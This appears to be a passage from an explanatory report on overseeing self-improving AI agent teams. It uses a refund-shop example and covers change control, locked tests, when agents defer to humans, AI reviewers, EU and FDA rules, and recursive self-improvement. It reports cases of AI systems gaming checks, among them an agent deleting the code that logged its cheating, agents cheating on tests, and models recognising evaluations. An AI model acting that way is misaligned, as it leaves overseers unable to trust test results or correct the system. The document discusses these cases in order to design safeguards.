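The trilemma paper suggests several remedies but does not test them. Only some of these remedies supply information about π*. The table adds two options, real-world tests and fixed safety data.

| Remedy | What it adds about π* | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | New judgements | Reviewers may never see rare failures |
| Real-world tests | Only what the test measures | Success may have nothing to do with safety |
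| Fixed safety data | Nothing new, but it preserves old judgements | The data may become outdated |
| Return to a saved version | Nothing new, but it restores old behaviour | The system also loses useful changes |
| Random outside data | Only what the data happens to contain | It may not concern safety |
| More random output | Nothing | It can make unsafe behaviour likelier too |
| Forgetting old memories | Nothing | It may remove safety lessons |

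Human review adds the most, but random checks have the same difficulty with rare behaviour as training does. A reviewer has to read about 3,000 random samples to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in 0.1 percent of cases, and about 30,000 if it occurs in 0.01 percent. The shop's clerk should therefore look specifically for suspicious refunds rather than check at random.

Fixed safety data avoids the sampling problem. If the shop adds ten fraudulent requests with correct responses to every 1,000 training samples, the data will always include examples of the correct behaviour. This applies the old remedy for catastrophic forgetting to safety. It protects only the behaviours someone thought to include, so it can't help with a new kind of fraud.

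How much outside data a system needs remains uncertain. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) reviews conflicting results on whether mixing real and generated data prevents models from deteriorating, and suggests that each round of training may need fresh real data. A single batch of real data collected before deployment may not be enough.

A system can also be in constant contact with the world and still be isolated, if that contact gives it no information about safety. In Absolute Zero, the program that checks answers shows whether code works, but not whether it is malware. Similarly, a customer's five-star rating may reveal nothing about whether a refund was honest, while a bank's report that the refund went to a fraudster does.

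Making the agents' output more random, one of the proposed remedies, is a poor substitute for such information. Developers do this by raising a setting called temperature. When Kong and colleagues raised it from 0 to 2, the vocabulary of one model, Phi-4, grew 36-fold, but its diversity of meaning within a conversation fell from 0.15 to 0.02. Brief outside disturbances every 30 rounds did not reliably help either.

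Deleting the oldest part of an agent's memory, as the proponents suggest, could even make matters worse, because in a system that drifts over time, the oldest memories may be the safest.

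## How can people oversee a system that changes after it was tested?

People can give an adaptive system new judgements about safety, but each approval covers only the version they examined. If the shop's manager approves the refund team in March and the team makes 100 changes by June, the manager has never seen the system that now handles refunds. Suppose each change has a 1 percent chance of adding a fault that nobody notices. The chance that the June version contains at least one is

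1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

or 63 percent.

The manager can't solve this by having someone review everything. If all three agents save a note after each of 2,000 monthly refund requests, they write 6,000 notes a month. A clerk who spends one minute on each needs 100 hours. The clerk would also tend to miss the few bad ones. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a target missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one in 100 did.

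### Change control

Software engineers have a similar problem with ordinary updates. They handle it through change control, in which nobody edits the running system directly and every change has to pass a series of checks. *Agent Governance for Self-Evolving AI Agents* (2026), a literature review that describes itself as a research draft, adapts this process to agents that propose their own changes. In the shop, its seven steps might work like this:

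1. An agent describes the change, the cases that prompted it and the version it would replace. The change goes into a queue and has no effect yet.
2. A copy of the team tries the change in isolation, with a payment system that moves no money.
3. The copy takes safety tests as well as tests of refund accuracy.
4. A program, a clerk or a manager approves or rejects the change, depending on how much damage it could do.
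5. The new version handles a small share of real requests.
6. The shop compares its results with those of the old version.
7. The shop keeps the change, suspends it or goes back to the saved version.

The review proposes this sequence but doesn't test it, and some steps have better evidence than others. Safety tests have good support. For example, running malware requests before deployment would have exposed the drop in refusals that AFlow's new workflow caused. The test should cover the whole team, because in the sepsis experiments a single agent's behaviour poorly predicted what a team of the same agents would do.

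The case for a limited release rests mainly on experience with ordinary software. If the new version handles 10 percent of the refunds, or 200 a month, and makes a serious mistake in 1 percent of them, the shop can expect two such mistakes in the first month instead of 20. But there is a 13 percent chance that none will appear that month, so a month without serious mistakes is weak evidence of safety. With agents that learn, the two versions also need separate memories during the release. Otherwise the old version could pick up the new one's mistakes from shared notes, and the shop would have no unaffected version to compare against or return to.

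### A note, a tool and a model

The same steps can take minutes or weeks. The table applies them to three changes in the customer-service team.

| Step | A note about bundle refunds | A bundle calculator | A new model for all three agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | Old bundle cases, with and without the note | Invented orders, no network access | Old requests of every type |
| Safety tests | Single items and dishonest requests | Faulty prices, attempts to read other customers' orders | Fraud, privacy, refusals and teamwork |
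| Approval | Automatic if it stays within existing refund rules | An engineer reads the code and sets its permissions | An engineer and the manager |
| Release | The refund agent only, for 90 days unless renewed | 10 percent of bundle refunds | 5 percent of all requests, then more in stages |
| Monitoring | A clerk checks some refunds that used the note | Comparison with amounts worked out by hand | Results for each type of request |
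| Reversal | Delete the note and everything derived from it | Remove the tool and the prompts that call it | Restore the old model and check notes written since |

A note can be as dangerous as a new model if it changes who gets paid. A one-sentence note in a memory file, such as "Pay the full list price when a customer complains twice", amounts to a new refund policy. So the shop should judge a change by what it would allow the agents to do. For example, it could send the clerk every note that mentions amounts, approvals or exceptions. If 2 percent of the 6,000 notes meet that test, the clerk has 120 to read, which takes about two hours.

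Some bad notes will get past such a filter because agents can word the same rule in many ways. A limit in the payment program, such as never refunding more than the customer paid, would apply regardless of what is in the notes. This limit would not stop the shop from refunding $80 instead of $64 for the headphones, since the customer paid $120 for the bundle, but it would cap the loss.

The new model needs the most care because it changes both the reviewer and the agents being reviewed. During the limited release, the shop could keep the reviewer on the old model so that a fault in the new one would not affect both the proposal and the check.

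### Parts that agents should not be able to edit

Change control fails if the system can alter the controls, as the Darwin Gödel Machine agent did when it deleted the code that recorded evidence of cheating. *Agent Governance for Self-Evolving AI Agents* argues that designers should separate an agent's ability to learn from its authority to act. For example, a refund agent may learn how a payment tool works in an isolated trial without gaining the right to make payments. It may ask for wider permissions but never grant them to itself. OptAgent's coordinator, which can add tools to a specialist's list, would break this rule unless something outside the system approved each addition.

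The shop can enforce the separation by keeping the payment password away from the agents. They send each proposed refund to a small program that checks the order, the amount and the required approval, then pays. The program runs under an account that the agents can't use, and it also writes the log. The same protection should cover:

- permissions and spending limits
- safety tests and held-out cases
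- logs and counts of earlier tests
- saved versions
- the program that approves changes, and the means of stopping the system

Agents can read some of these, such as their own spending limits, without much risk. They should not read the tests, because cheating in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments was more common when agents could see the checker's code.

There is good evidence that editable tests are dangerous, but locking them doesn't guarantee reliable results. Anthropic's agents cheated even without access to the correct answers, and isolation can fail, as METR found with OpenAI's agents. A locked test may also be wrong or out of date. When the refund policy changes, a person has to update the tests, and until then the system may reject improvements and keep its mistakes.

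### When should an agent ask a person?

Even when people check changes to a system, its agents still need help with individual cases. In *Adaptive Collaboration with Humans*, Yang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained teams of agents to decide when to ask an expert. In each round, an agent can endorse another agent's answer, write a new one or defer to the expert. A correct answer earns the most reward if the agent endorsed it, slightly less if the agent wrote it, and the least if the agent deferred.

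If an existing answer has probability p of being correct, the expert has probability q, and deferring costs C, an agent that maximises this reward should defer rather than endorse the answer when

q − C > p

For example, if q is 0.95 and C is 0.15, an agent should ask the expert only when the existing answer is less than 80 percent likely to be correct. When it asks, the expert's answer also becomes a training example, so the team may later be able to solve similar problems alone.

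The table shows the effect of the full training on a small Llama model.

| Test | Deferrals before | Deferrals after | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 29% | 17% | 88.2% | 89.9% |
| Competition mathematics | 24% | 12% | 33.3% | 35.8% |
| General knowledge | 19% | 5% | 68.3% | 73.6% |

The agents asked the expert less often and answered slightly better. Most of the drop in deferrals came after training on the expert's answers. The trained model also improved when it worked alone, with its single-call accuracy on school mathematics rising from 72.8 to 82.1 percent. So the agents seem to have learned from the expert rather than just learning to avoid asking.

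But the "expert" was another language model, GPT-4o mini, so the experiment can't show how people would cope with the requests, or what agents would learn from a tired reviewer who approves everything. A lower deferral rate also doesn't prove that the agents asked at the right times. On competition mathematics, the trained team got 64 percent of the problems wrong but deferred in only 12 percent of its decisions. More deferrals would not necessarily have fixed the errors, because GPT-4o mini might have failed many of those problems too.

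For oversight, the cost of a mistake should also enter the decision. If a wrong refund costs the shop L dollars and asking the clerk costs c, the agent should ask when

(q − p) · L > c

Suppose the clerk is right 98 percent of the time and costs $2 per case. If a mistake would cost $5, the agent should ask the clerk when its own answer is less than 58 percent likely to be right. If a mistake would cost $200, it should ask when that probability is below 97 percent.

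An agent that has learned a bad rule may be too confident in it to ask for help. The habit of asking can also fade, as the habit of writing programs did in Han and colleagues' experiments. So the shop also needs fixed rules that apply however confident the agent is, such as sending every refund above $100 to the clerk.

### AI reviewers and recognisable tests

Having a language model review proposed changes can also reduce the clerk's work, though this works better for some decisions than others. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals in 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for people. With 92 pairs, the standard error is about 5 points, so this is fairly weak evidence that even the best model does better than guessing. When Sarah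 Wang repeated the test in November, two newer models scored close to chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

A reviewer can test a bundle calculator on examples with known answers, but a choice between research proposals is harder to check. TASTE is therefore a warning mainly about open-ended decisions, such as whether a new workflow will make the team safer over the next year. AI checks have done well on narrower tasks, as Al-Tawaha and colleagues' monitor did with memory-related violations.

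Adding more AI reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. If two reviewers each miss 20 percent of harmful changes and their mistakes are independent, both would miss only 4 percent. Two copies of the same model may miss the same changes, leaving the figure close to 20 percent. A cautious design would let AI reviewers reject a change or pass it to a person, but not approve a risky change alone. A poor reviewer could then waste time but couldn't overrule the other checks.

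If the system keeps submitting variations of a harmful change, one can also pass the safety tests by luck, so the approval program should count rejections and refer the change to a person for review after a few.

Models may also recognise the tests. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), reports that a recent model often considered that it might be in an evaluation. This makes good test results less reassuring, though it doesn't show that a model would behave worse in real use. A trial with invented customers and a fake payment system may be especially easy to recognise. The shop could replay real requests with the names removed, then compare the trial with what happens after release. If the team stops 95 percent of fraudulent requests in tests but, after release, only 60 percent of those the bank later confirms as fraud, the tests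 are too easy or the team behaves differently in them.

### The law on systems that keep learning

Regulators have had to decide whether every update to an approved AI system needs a new approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses this for medical devices with predetermined change control plans. In 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve these plans, and in December 2024 the agency published final guidance on them for AI-enabled devices.

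A manufacturer submits the plan with its application to sell the device. The plan lists the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can release each change without a new application if it passes its planned tests. For example, the maker of a program that detects strokes might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners and release the new version only if its accuracy stays above a set level.

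The FDA recommends that a plan contain a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. This approach suits scheduled retraining better than an agent that invents tools nobody has listed. The shop could still approve a class of changes in advance, such as adding calculators that read order data and have no access to payments.

The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule for "high-risk" systems, which include recruitment tools and safety-related parts of some products. A refund team wouldn't normally count as high-risk, but the same agents would if the shop used them to rank job applicants. Before a provider sells or uses a high-risk system, it must check the system against the Act's requirements in a conformity assessment. Providers of recruitment tools carry out this assessment themselves.

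Under Article 43 of the AI Act, a system may keep learning without a new assessment if the provider determined the changes in advance, assessed them and documented them. In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, Schnurr (2026) adds that the changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. Article 15 requires developers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs affect what it later learns from, and to address any loops that remain. For example, a recruitment agent that shortlists mostly graduates of one university might later learn only from their interviews.

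The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of the requirements for high-risk systems. EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* gives the general date, which covers Article 43.

| Provision | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Definition of a substantial modification (Article 3) | 2 February 2025 |
| Conformity assessment and planned changes (Article 43) | 2 August 2026 |
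| Feedback loops and other requirements for listed uses, such as recruitment (Article 15 and related articles) | 2 December 2027 |
| The same requirements for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Article 43 therefore already applies, but it will have little practical effect until the requirements covered by the assessment also apply. Most systems in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their designs change significantly afterwards. An adaptive system might lose that exemption by redesigning its own workflow.

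### A change that nobody foresaw

Under the AI Act, an unforeseen change requires a new conformity assessment only if it affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. Such a change is a substantial modification, and the modified system counts as a new one. Schnurr notes that EU product guidance lets providers avoid repeating tests on aspects that the change didn't affect.

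Schnurr's paper, part of a series that received support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, gives the example of a retailer with a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer starts using the tool to decide on internal promotions, gives it attendance data and adds video analysis. These changes probably amount to a substantial modification, in which case the retailer takes over the provider's legal duties because it made them. The answer is less clear if the retailer only retrains the tool on the past year's applications, or if the vendor replaces the underlying language model with a newer one. In June 2026, the European Commission was still preparing guidelines on what counts as a substantial modification.

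Changing one part of a system can also affect parts that nobody changed. Schnurr describes a hospital where one system estimates each patient's risk before surgery and another uses the estimate to set its alarms after surgery. An update allowed by the first system's approved plan recalibrates it and makes it more accurate for elderly patients. But the second system's developers set its alarms using the old estimates, so it may now miss patients who are getting worse. The combination is less safe, even though neither system has necessarily undergone a substantial modification. Agents that learn separately can cause the same problem.

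Agents may also extend their own work. For example, a general assistant may enter a high-risk area if it starts comparing job applicants without being assigned that task. Schnurr argues that the Act's rule on changes of purpose fits such cases poorly because it was written for changes that a person or company deliberately chooses.

Schnurr points out that providers can choose strategically how widely to define the first assessment, so they could try to avoid unforeseen changes by writing a very broad plan. But a plan that allowed an agent to "improve any tool" would give an assessor nothing specific to test. A more useful plan would name the permitted changes and require the current version to stay in use whenever the system proposed anything else. If an unplanned change had already taken effect, the provider would have to suspend it, restore the earlier version and check the decisions the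 system made after the change.

### How much autonomy?

Every check delays useful changes as well as harmful ones. Suppose a change would save the shop $400 a month and the checks take six weeks, so waiting costs $600. If 2 percent of such changes would cause a $50,000 loss and the checks catch 80 percent of those, they prevent an average loss of $800 per change and are worth the delay. If the possible loss is only $5,000, they prevent an average of $80, and the shop should use a quicker check. Slow approval can also leave a known danger in place, so the shop might let the team lower its own refund limit at once but require approval to raise it again.

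People disagree more sharply about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a better one, which then designs a better one still. A July 2026 essay on the Chinese site Huxiu, *当AI开始自己造自己* ("When AI starts to build itself"), proposes basing the safeguards on how much of the process AI carries out.

| Level | What the AI does | Proposed safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Helps people with ordinary research | No additional limits |
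| 2 | Optimises automatically towards a fixed goal | Isolation and logs |
| 3 | Forms hypotheses and changes its own structure | Limited resources and permissions, outside tests |
| 4 | Carries out most of the development process | A special licence and continuous audits |
| 5 | Completes the whole cycle of self-improvement | No unsupervised development; international assessment |

AFlow would probably belong at level 2 and hyperagents at level 3. The essay also proposes that humans approve every major change before deployment and that no single system control all stages of the process. It doesn't test whether the levels match the risk, and a level 2 system with access to payments could do more damage than a level 3 system in a sealed laboratory.

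The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, has started a project on recursive self-improvement with an initial grant of $875,000. It reports that there are no agreed signals for when self-improvement should trigger closer monitoring. Its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* proposes to identify thresholds for action and develop ways to monitor self-improving systems and escalate concerns. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, the project's leader, Krystal Jackson, asks how to distinguish true self-improvement from routine AI development, and which arrangements need stronger safeguards. Any useful threshold has to make that distinction, because one that covers every note a system saves will stop ordinary learning, while one that covers only complete autonomy may take effect too late.

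*On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, from the newsletter Hyperdimensional, opposes setting legal standards now. It accepts that the standards may be important but doubts that policymakers could design them well, and it expects advanced AI to change both what rules can achieve and which rules are desirable. This is a reasonable objection to detailed technical rules, which could soon be out of date. It is weaker against basic controls, such as logs that the system can't edit, because these don't depend on predicting how the technology will develop.

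Competition makes it harder for a laboratory to wait for better tests. One that waits may fall behind one that doesn't, and each may go ahead because it expects the other to. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) analyses the decision to start recursive self-improvement when another party faces the same choice, and argues that researchers still lack clear frameworks for thinking about likely outcomes. Nobody can yet estimate the harm it might cause in the way a shop can estimate what a bad refund costs and set its checks accordingly.
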